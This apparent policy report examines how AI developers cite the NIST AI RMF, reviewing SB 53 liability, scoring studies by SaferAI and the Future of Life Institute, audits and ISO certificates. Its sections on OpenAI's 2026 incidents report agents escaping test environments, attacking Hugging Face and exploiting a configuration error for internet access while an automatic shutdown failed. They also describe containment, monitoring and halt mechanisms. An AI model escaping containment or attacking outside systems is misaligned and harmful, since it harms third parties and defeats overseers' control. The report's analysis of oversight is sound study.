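The claim that OpenAI's approach was "informed by" the AI RMF would be false if nobody who shaped the approach had used the framework, which is unlikely. OpenAI told the OECD in 2025 that its risk programmes aligned with the framework, so some of its staff had presumably read it. Borrowing a single idea from it might be enough to make the claim true.

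The Attorney General would have a slightly better chance of proving that the sentence was misleading. Internal emails might show, for example, that OpenAI's safety team finished its risk tiers without consulting NIST, and that a lawyer then added the AI RMF to satisfy California's clause. In that case, a reader who took the sentence to mean that NIST had influenced the tiers would have been misled. But the state would also have to show that the statement was materially misleading, and a court seems unlikely to find that one name in a list mattered much to anyone. OpenAI could also reply that it wrote the sentence in good faith about its approach as a whole.

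Outsiders wouldn't have those emails, but an employee might. SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the Attorney General if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team would probably qualify, but a lawyer or policy writer who had drafted the sentence might not. They would otherwise have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

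The state can also act when a large developer doesn't comply with its own framework, because that breaks the law too. This doesn't help with "informed by", because the phrase doesn't commit a developer to any future conduct. Other companies have chosen wording that is easier for the state to enforce.

| Developer | Statement about standards | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The AI RMF informs its approach | Proof that the AI RMF had no influence on the approach |
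| Microsoft | It leverages the AI RMF for new generative AI | Records of teams building and releasing models without using it |
| Microsoft | It will highlight how it aligns with standards | A long period in which it publishes nothing on the subject |
| xAI | It evaluates the standards during annual reviews | A year with no such evaluation |
| xAI | It integrates them into benchmarks and safeguards | No benchmark or safeguard that it can trace to them |

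xAI has taken on the most legal risk. An investigator could ask for the record of its last annual review and for one safeguard that it had based on the AI RMF. If xAI could produce neither, it would have difficulty defending the statement as reasonable, though the state would still have to show that the falsehood was material.

SB 53's ban on false statements may therefore discourage the detail that would make these citations useful. A company that lists the AI RMF subcategories it applies gives the Attorney General specific claims to check, while a company that writes "informed by" gives the state almost nothing to check. OpenAI's wording is consistent with this incentive. It told the OECD, in answers where a false statement carried no penalty under SB 53, that its governance and risk programmes "align" with the AI RMF. In the document it wrote for California, it used the weaker phrase "informed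 by". A lawyer reviewing both statements would have preferred the second, but they cover somewhat different programmes, so legal caution may not be the only reason for the difference.

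## Studies that score the published frameworks

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, but the state doesn't grade them. Three groups outside government have tried to. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives AI companies letter grades twice a year. Researchers at UC Berkeley, the only group of the three to start from the AI RMF, adapted NIST's guidance to suit developers of large models and tested it on existing models.

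### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, covers the twelve companies that had published a framework as promised under the Seoul commitments. Six other signatories, including the French developer Mistral, had not published one.

The criteria come from a model of risk management that Campos and colleagues put together in 2025, using established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The AI RMF appears in the study's bibliography, but SaferAI didn't derive the criteria from it. They fall into four equally weighted groups:

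- Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept, and the thresholds that follow from that.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards and the monitoring of whether they still work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks.

This is much the same ground as NIST's four functions, though NIST puts risk tolerance under Map.

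For each criterion, a researcher compared the framework with a checklist and gave it 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A bare acknowledgement of the topic scores 10%, and a decent account with important gaps scores 50%. Firm commitments score higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all 780 scores. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so anyone who disagrees with one can check the relevant passage.

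The criteria are demanding. For risk tolerance, for example, SaferAI's ideal is a probability combined with an amount of harm, such as less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. None of the twelve frameworks contains anything like this. OpenAI got 10% on that criterion because it puts numbers on severe harm but doesn't say how likely it is. An easier criterion can be met with a description in words. Meta got 75% on it for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk, while Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

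A developer could do everything NIST recommends under MAP 1.5 and still score 0% in SaferAI's assessment, because NIST lets developers state their risk tolerance in any form and keep it private.

### The scores

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
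| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver (South Korea) | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
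| Cohere (Canada) | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median is 18%. G42's third place deserves some caution, since SaferAI discloses that it helped write that company's framework.

These scores are for 2025 texts. For instance, SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which still contained the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. In an earlier round, covered in MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), Anthropic scored 35%, and Meta scored 22%, up from 14% in 2024. Meta's rise is hard to interpret because SaferAI's 2024 ratings also considered system cards and published research.

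SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational and didn't expect a young industry to match nuclear power, so a score of 34% is not equivalent to failing an exam. It is fairer to compare a company's score with what its competitors have already achieved. A company that copied the highest-scoring passage on each criterion from any of the frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. SaferAI calls this score the peer ceiling.

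The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. For risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39%. SaferAI suggests that developers have left mature governance practices unused, whereas good methods for analysing frontier risks may not exist yet. That explanation is only partly convincing, because some of risk analysis and evaluation, such as writing down an acceptable level of harm, requires no new science either.

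A company could state the harm it will tolerate long before it could measure precisely whether a model stays within that limit.

Scores on some criteria were low for almost every company. Nine of the twelve companies got 0% for looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, and the other three got no more than 10%. All twelve got 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Seven companies got 0% for internal audit, and only Anthropic scored above 25% for having an executive risk officer.

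Ten of the twelve developers scored at least 50% on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but none reached 25% on risk tolerance. The frameworks are therefore fairly informative about the decision in MANAGE 1.1 and nearly useless on the tolerance in MAP 1.5.

SaferAI also lowered some scores when companies revised their texts. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, but version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments.

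### Do companies that cite the AI RMF score higher?

Five of the twelve companies answered the OECD's questionnaire in 2025 and have comparable records on NIST. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI named the AI RMF in their answers about standards, and their frontier frameworks score about 24% on average. The frameworks from Amazon and Anthropic, which didn't name it, average 26%.

The scores show no sign of an advantage for the companies that cite NIST, but five companies are too few to rule one out. Without Anthropic, the second group's score would fall to 18% and the companies that cite NIST would be ahead. Even if all three citing companies had outscored both of the others, that result would occur by chance one time in ten, because there are only ten ways to divide five companies into a group of three and a group of two.

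A more basic problem with the comparison is that SaferAI scored only the frontier frameworks, while Microsoft's use of NIST appears mostly in its annual reports. Microsoft got 7% for risk identification, joint lowest of the twelve, yet its 2026 report describes a central catalogue of dozens of AI risks under NIST's Map function. Google told the OECD that it follows the AI RMF. Google DeepMind's framework came third from bottom on governance, but Google had described its launch reviews in a different document.

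OpenAI's Preparedness Framework scored 33% without mentioning the AI RMF, so a developer evidently doesn't need to cite NIST to write one of the better frameworks. The AI RMF may still be useful for frontier risks.

### The AI Safety Index

For the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the nine. One area, Safety Frameworks, has four indicators with the same names as SaferAI's groups.

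Under risk identification, the reviewers consider whether a company looks for risks systematically, through literature reviews, red teaming and threat modelling. Under analysis and evaluation, they look for measurable thresholds that trigger particular responses. Treatment covers model security, safeguards in use, positive evidence of safety, and monitoring throughout the model's life. The reviewers weigh the four indicators as they see fit and give one grade for the whole area, without publishing a grade for each indicator. The institute then averages the reviewers' grades.

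The table compares these grades with SaferAI's scores for the five companies that both groups assessed. The December grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | SaferAI, overall | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
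| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The similar rankings are weak confirmation because the institute took its four indicators from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied. Its own reviewers did only the grading, so they could easily have missed any passage that SaferAI overlooked.

In December 2025, the index gave Google DeepMind and Anthropic the same grade, although SaferAI's scores for the two were 14 percentage points apart. SaferAI attributes such differences to its narrow focus on explicit commitments, which lowers Google DeepMind's score because the company often uses discretionary language.

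After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its grade rose in the next edition. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse that decision, but also praises the policy's detail and its commitments to outside audits. A single letter grade can't show that a framework improved in one respect and worsened in another.

The grades don't depend only on published frameworks. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, each got a D- in this area without publishing one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. DeepSeek, which also has no published framework, got an F.

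The reviewers agree with SaferAI about the weakest point. The institute advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. It criticises xAI for having no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

To help the reviewers, the institute matched its indicators to the EU Code of Practice and to state laws including SB 53, but not to the AI RMF. A company's grade is therefore not evidence of whether it follows NIST's guidance.

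### Berkeley's version of the NIST framework

In 2023, researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a profile of the NIST AI RMF for the most capable models. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) called it the most detailed set of recommendations then available for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and noted that the AI RMF itself doesn't focus on frontier models.

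Version 1.1 of the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) keeps NIST's numbering and adds advice for developers of large models under the subcategories. It also incorporates actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile. The minimum for anyone using the profile is nine high-priority steps, which cover 11 of the 72 subcategories.

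Several of these steps are stricter than the NIST items they belong to:

| Subcategory | NIST's outcome | Berkeley's high-priority step |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.5 | Determine and document risk tolerances | Set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks |
| MAP 5.1 | Document the likelihood and size of each impact | Identify whether the model could have catastrophic impacts |
| MEASURE 1.1 | Choose methods for measuring the most significant risks | Use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities |
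| MANAGE 1.1 | Decide whether development or deployment should proceed | Check all the high-priority steps before major investments as well as before release |

For MAP 1.5, Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley quote NIST's passage about ceasing development when catastrophic risks are present. The passage comes from NIST's general discussion of risk, and they attach it to a numbered item that an assessor can check. They still don't set a numerical threshold for unacceptable risk.

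The team has also applied the profile retrospectively to well-known models. For a step such as red teaming, an assessor looks for evidence in what the developer has published about the model and rates how far that evidence meets the guidance. For version 1.1, the team tested newer models and moved the results into a separate document. Both rounds covered models that developers have since replaced, so the ratings are now mainly of historical interest.

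In the most recent study, from April 2026, assessors at UC Berkeley checked Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic against a list of priority practices for general-purpose models, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The assessors found that some companies followed the practices more closely than others. They recommended fuller documentation and stronger controls, for example in how companies assess risks and manage models after release.

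This is the closest thing to an outsider's crosswalk, and unlike a company's own, it can show that a practice is missing. But the assessors measure companies against Berkeley's guidance, which recommends more than NIST does, so a developer with a low rating under MAP 1.5 might have documented its risk tolerance exactly as NIST recommends.

Berkeley's profile also weakens the excuse that the AI RMF is too general for frontier frameworks. A developer could have started from this version, which covers biological weapons, deception by models and loss of control. It would still have had to write its own capability thresholds, because the profile has none.

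### Do short public documents understate internal practice?

All three groups rely mainly on what companies publish, so a developer with a low score can reply that it does more than it writes down. SaferAI accepts that a company with strong practices and a thin document could score below one with weak practices and a detailed document.

There is some evidence that companies do more than their published frameworks show. In 2022, Anthropic published research describing open-ended red teaming, which looks for unknown problems. SaferAI gave it no credit for this because Anthropic didn't commit in its policy to continuing the practice. Microsoft also has a catalogue of risks that hardly appears in its frontier framework. The penalties in SB 53 give companies a further reason to write less.

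The reply is less convincing for other criteria. A company that already has an internal audit team for AI risk could say so in one sentence without helping an attacker. Microsoft mentioned independent internal audit and got 50%, the highest score on that criterion. Companies have an obvious reason to keep security measures secret, but Amazon spent nearly three pages on its own, down to its encryption standards, and got 74% for them, while xAI and Naver got 0%.

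Risk tolerance may be the exception. A developer that had privately decided to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of mass deaths would have strong reasons not to publish that figure. A company could therefore score low on risk tolerance either because it has never set a limit or because it would be embarrassed to disclose the one it has.

The Future of Life Institute let companies fill such gaps by answering a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and they took the top five places in the index. Disclosure may have helped their scores, or companies with more to report may have been more willing to answer. Even with the survey answers, no company got more than a B- for its safety framework. The institute couldn't verify individual answers and had to assume that official reports were true.

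Published documents can also overstate what a company does, so a scorer who doesn't check whether promises were kept gives full credit for broken ones. SaferAI notes that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, September 2026) reports a watchdog's complaint that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had promised.

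SaferAI can also give a company credit for a poor procedure, such as a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. Outside audits don't necessarily solve this problem. Anthropic got 75% for promising a roughly annual third-party review, but under the 2025 policy the reviewer would check only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures had kept the risk down.

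## Outside assessments, certificates and incidents

Google claims that its cloud AI achieved a "mature" rating. Of everything in these companies' reports, this comes closest to the fifth step of the citation scale, an outside assessment against the AI RMF. Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm that sells assessments and advice, did the work and went through all 72 of the framework's subcategories, but the public accounts of it are two blog posts, and neither contains a score.

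### How Google Cloud became "mature"

In *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI*, Manfra and Godfrey of Google Cloud write that the company invited Coalfire to measure the "alignment and maturity" of its processes. Pote, Shurbutt and colleagues (2024) give the assessor's account in *Coalfire Partners with Google Cloud to Assess AI Governance and Security Risks*. In late 2023, Coalfire examined Vertex AI, the platform on which Google's cloud customers build and run AI applications. It turned each subcategory of the NIST framework into an assessment objective and considered how Google tested and validated its AI throughout a system's life. It also assessed readiness for ISO/IEC 42001, interviewing staff as a certification auditor would and classifying gaps as major or minor.

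Coalfire presents its results as three lessons for other companies, with Google as the good example in each. Google Cloud had added an analysis of harms from AI to its existing risk assessment. It drew on specialists in AI, security, privacy, compliance, risk and ethics to govern AI. It also checked for inaccurate or unfair outputs with automated tests, human reviewers and red teaming. Coalfire reports no gaps, although the purpose of a readiness assessment is to find them.

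The word "mature" appears in the headline of Google's post and in a quotation from a Coalfire assessor, who says that Google's AI principles "provide a mature foundation for AI development". Neither post defines the term, describes a scale or explains what a lower grade would have been. By February 2025, Google was listing a "'mature' rating" among its achievements in its annual report. Google asked Coalfire to measure maturity, so Coalfire may have used an unpublished scale, but the published evidence shows only that one assessor used the word to describe Google's AI principles.

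The same assessor dates those principles back "more than a decade", but Google adopted them in 2018. Coalfire's own post swaps two of the framework's functions, describing Manage as quantifying risks and Measure as preparing for them. It also attributes a passage about lines of responsibility to GOVERN 3.2 instead of GOVERN 2.1. These errors are in marketing posts and don't prove that the assessment was careless. But readers have to take the assessor's word for the result, and it would be reassuring if the assessor had described the functions correctly.

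Neither post discloses who paid for the assessment, but Google commissioned it, and clients normally pay for such work. Coalfire has other business with Google. Its *Evaluation of Google Services* (2025) mentions that Coalfire carried out Google's annual federal security assessment, and Coalfire (2026) announced that it would integrate its compliance software with Google Cloud's audit product. That deal came more than two years after the Vertex AI assessment, so it can hardly have influenced the result. In most industries, companies pay their own auditors, and the usual protection is a public standard with a clear pass mark, which the AI RMF lacks.

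Coalfire's work on other NIST documents provides examples of more useful disclosure. *Google Services and Workspace NIST SP 800-171r3 Compliance* (2024), a letter Coalfire wrote for Google's customers, names the standard, the services and the reporting period. The federal assessment gives exact dates and states plainly that Google had effectively implemented its security controls. Both use lists of specific requirements, so an assessor can determine whether Google meets them, but the AI RMF's outcomes are too open-ended for an assessor to do the same.

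Another limitation, for anyone worried about catastrophic risk, is that the rating covers Google Cloud, which sells a platform, and not Google DeepMind, which trains the company's most capable models. DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, several months after the assessment. Coalfire's findings could help a bank decide whether to run a loan application on Vertex AI, but they don't cover how Google decides that a new model is too dangerous to release.

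### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

The readiness assessment helped prepare Google for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. By February 2025, Google had reported that certification for the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace. The assessment also covered the NIST framework, which has no equivalent certification.

ISO writes the standard but leaves certification to independent firms. Their auditors examine a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews it uses to control its AI work. Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard set the requirements, from leadership and planning to internal audit and improvement. Annex A adds a list of controls, and a company can leave one out if it justifies the omission in writing.

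Suppose a company's rules require an impact assessment before every launch. The auditor interviews the people responsible, picks some recent launches and asks for the records. If one assessment is missing, the auditor would probably record a minor nonconformity for the company to fix. If the company had never done any assessments, that would be a major nonconformity and could cost the company its certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks in between.

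Companies can fail this test. Passing it is stronger evidence than a company's own claim to be "aligned" with the AI RMF, because someone outside the company has looked at records that the public never sees. But the standard, like the AI RMF, lets the company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The auditor in the example would check that the impact assessments exist and that staff followed the procedure, while the company would still decide whether the products were safe enough to launch.

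| Company | Position on ISO/IEC 42001 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Reports certification | Some products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Amazon Web Services | Announced certification in November 2024 | Initially four services, including Bedrock, its platform for using large models |
| Google | Reported certification by February 2025 | The Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace |
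| Anthropic | Announced certification in January 2025 | Its AI management system |
| OpenAI | Was reviewing the standard in 2025 and cited it as an influence in 2026 | Neither statement is evidence of a certificate |

The certificates differ so much in scope that treating them as equivalent would mislead a customer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google obtained certificates for products and platforms. A certificate for Bedrock covers how Amazon runs the service, and it wouldn't extend to how Anthropic trained the models that Amazon offers there. Anthropic is the only certificate holder in the table whose main business is developing frontier models, so its certificate comes closest to the work that frontier safety frameworks cover. Even so, the auditor assesses the management system, and Anthropic sets its own capability thresholds.

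OpenAI could describe its approach as informed by ISO 42001 without ever hiring an auditor.

Companies have a commercial reason to seek the ISO certificate. A hospital or bank that buys AI software has to check its suppliers. Few buyers can inspect a supplier's governance themselves, but they can ask for a certificate, and a supplier without one may lose the contract. The AI RMF can't serve this purpose because NIST doesn't certify anyone. Certification also costs a large cloud company less than it might seem. As Pote and colleagues point out, ISO's management standards share a structure, so a company already certified for information security has much of the system in place. Google, for example, reused its process for setting security objectives.

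Developers often cite the ISO standard and the AI RMF together, probably because the ISO standard gives customers a document to file and American customers and officials already know the AI RMF's vocabulary.

Amazon's cloud business uses the AI RMF mainly in that second way, offering it in customer material as guidance for assessing the AI applications that customers build. This is sensible advice, since a customer knows what an application is for and whom it could harm, and Amazon often doesn't. But the customer is the one managing the risk. A monitoring tool that helps a retailer carry out the Measure function is no evidence that Amazon followed that function when it developed its Nova models. When the OECD asked Amazon about its own use of standards, Amazon named none.

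### Two pauses at OpenAI

Certificates and ratings describe a company's procedures as they were when assessed. Incidents test some of the same procedures without notice, and OpenAI had several in 2026.

In July, research agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, although the attack had shown how urgent they were. OpenAI also pointed to Astra and to the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which it had promised to pause development.

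This is fairly good evidence that a published safety document affected what a developer did. The company wrote a threshold in April 2025 and applied it sixteen months later, to its real disadvantage. The AI RMF, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't mention, contains no such threshold.

The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model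 involved.

### Are OpenAI's new rules tied to NIST?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now handles a model in three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next.

OpenAI changes its protections as a model moves from research to public release. During research, it assumes it can't yet trust the model's behaviour, so it depends on containment and monitoring. Employees then use the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Containment offers much less protection there, so OpenAI relies more on tests of the model's behaviour, automatic filters and close monitoring. After public release, it also investigates suspicious users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens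 model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra. Microsoft's annual reports never name a product that reviewers held back.

Most of these changes would fit easily under AI RMF subcategories.

| Change at OpenAI | Closest AI RMF item | What OpenAI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Staged reviews | MANAGE 1.1: whether development or deployment should proceed | A separate decision before staff use and before public release |
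| Safety cases | MEASURE 2.6: evaluation demonstrates that the system is safe | A structured argument that sets out the evidence |
| A central system for halting research jobs | MANAGE 2.4: mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system | A stop within 35 seconds of the order |
| Disclosure of incidents | MANAGE 4.3: communication about incidents and errors | Any employee can propose an incident for publication |

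OpenAI attributes the stricter requirements to the Hugging Face attack, which showed that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain its most capable models. In the guidelines it published during the second pause, OpenAI looked to older safety-critical industries for safety cases, but conceded that AI would be harder to assess as rigorously because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. None of the headings in *Managing frontier AI risk* refers to NIST, and neither does EconoTimes' summary. Even if the document mentions NIST in passing elsewhere, OpenAI's explanation of why it changed its rules starts with its own failures.

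The match in the table is therefore better evidence of the AI RMF's breadth than of its influence. OpenAI's earlier arrangements would also have matched. On 19 September, a crosswalk row for MANAGE 2.4 could truthfully have listed an automatic shutdown for research runs, even though that shutdown didn't work the next day.

### What one incident can test

An incident is most useful for testing a specific claim. If a developer had promised that an automatic system would stop any run that reached the internet, the events of 20 September would have disproved that claim. The same events support a claim that OpenAI monitors its research models, since the alert came quickly and a person responded. The eleven-day pause is a kind of evidence that no document can provide, because the company gave up training time on its most valuable models.

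The incident does not contradict OpenAI's statement to the OECD that its risk programmes "align" with the AI RMF. NIST expects things to go wrong, and much of the Manage function deals with responding to incidents and recovering from them. A critic could argue that a shutdown that fails isn't "in place". OpenAI could answer that it found the fault, stopped work and added two independent layers of protection, which is what a company following the Manage function should do. The claim is hard to test because it is loose enough that both would have a point.

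An outsider also can't tell from one incident how often OpenAI's controls fail. That would require knowing how many runs the company conducted and how many escapes it missed. Better monitoring finds more incidents, so a company that monitors closely and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that does neither. But according to EconoTimes, California alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments in at least 80 cases, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

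Incidents so far don't distinguish companies with certificates from those without, either. TechSpot notes that Anthropic has also admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Anthropic reports that it meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate evidently doesn't rule out this kind of failure, but two companies are far too few to tell whether certification makes it less likely.

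California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a company's assurances about its conduct can become a liability after an incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, dated 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the July attack that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has ruled on these allegations. Lawyers can use emails and logs to contradict an assurance about conduct, but they would have much more trouble challenging a statement that a company's practices were "informed by" the NIST framework.

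The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. A company's public assurances can therefore create legal risk even when they appear outside the documents SB 53 requires.

### The man who wrote the safety reports

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, two days after the pause ended, he argued that AI companies weren't being careful enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and wants the rigour of a nuclear plant. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he thinks a fast-paced culture raises the risk of failure.

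Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The November account partly supports this, since it describes stricter reviews and releases that OpenAI delayed. But OpenAI tightened its rules after an attack and an escape, which also fits the pattern Robinson criticised.

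Robinson's testimony deserves weight because few people were better placed to compare OpenAI's safety reports with the work behind them. But it is one person's judgement, and a claim that a culture is broken is much harder to check than a claim that a particular report was false. The testimony bears directly on the AI RMF because GOVERN 4.1 calls for policies and practices that foster a "safety-first mindset". A company can write such a policy quickly, but NIST warned that using its framework wouldn't produce the right culture.

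An assessor who only reads documents could not settle this dispute, but one who works inside the company and talks to its staff might. After the July attack, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* from OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. The rules for these assessments cover discussions with employees, publication, and conflicts of interest, including cooling-off periods. OpenAI has also backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

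OpenAI still chose these assessors and agreed on the terms with them. But the assessors are looking at the models and the monitoring that failed in September. Neither Coalfire's 72 objectives nor an ISO certificate would have required anyone to test those.

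## The historical record of influence

OpenAI attributed its stricter rules of November 2026 to an attack and an escape. The origins of the first frontier safety frameworks, which developers published between September 2023 and February 2025, are better documented. Several drafters named the people they had learned from, and the dates rule out some kinds of borrowing.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
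|---|---|
| 26 January 2023 | NIST releases version 1.0 of the AI RMF |
| 20 April 2023 | Anthropic calls on Congress to increase NIST's funding |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect |
| 26 September 2023 | METR, then called ARC Evals, publishes its proposal for such policies |
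| 27 October 2023 | The UK publishes a paper on emerging safety processes |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its first Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments |
| 26 July 2024 | NIST publishes draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models |
| February 2025 | Microsoft, Amazon and Meta publish their frameworks |
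| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |

The drafters could have taken their ideas from NIST, from METR and other AI laboratories, from governments at the British and Korean summits, or from the law. Each of these sources should have left traces, such as a credit, an unusual shared feature, a plausible order of dates, or a statement by someone involved. Dates can rule a source out but cannot confirm it. A shared feature is good evidence only if two drafters were unlikely to think of it independently.

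A developer might also write a policy because a government asked for one and then fill it with a competitor's ideas. Why companies wrote these documents and where the contents came from are therefore separate questions.

### NIST and the White House commitments

NIST had a good opportunity to influence frontier policy. The AI RMF was eight months old when Anthropic published its policy, and the US government had already recommended the framework for the most capable models. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to establish or join a forum to develop and adopt shared standards for frontier AI safety. The AI RMF was the only existing standard the White House named as an example.

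OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, which *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, describes as a follow-up to the commitments. Developers now credit the Forum in their frontier frameworks but rarely mention the AI RMF there.

Anthropic's first policy is the most revealing case because the company clearly knew NIST's work. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) listed the AI RMF among the highlights of that work. Five months later, Anthropic published the first frontier policy, a 22-page document on catastrophic risk that named neither the AI RMF nor NIST. It did recommend the Secure Software Development Framework, a NIST publication, for protecting the software behind Anthropic's more dangerous future models.

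Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous pathogens. The AI RMF has no comparable set of levels. Anthropic placed its existing models at level 2 and listed the security and testing it would need before it trained or released a level 3 model.

The White House commitments also clearly influenced Anthropic's security rules for level 2, which repeat the commitment on model weights almost word for word, including limits on access, a programme to detect insider threats and a secure environment for storing the weights. Anthropic also noted that its release measures for that level overlapped substantially with the commitments.

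Anthropic was therefore willing to use and credit government texts. The drafters might still have taken something from the AI RMF without mentioning it, such as documenting who makes a decision, but that habit is so common in large organisations that nobody could trace it to NIST.

### METR's proposal and the laboratories' own practice

The evidence for METR's influence is much stronger. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano were developing. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and said it "inspired our approach".

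Anthropic published its policy a week before METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), but ARC Evals had helped write that policy, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* points out.

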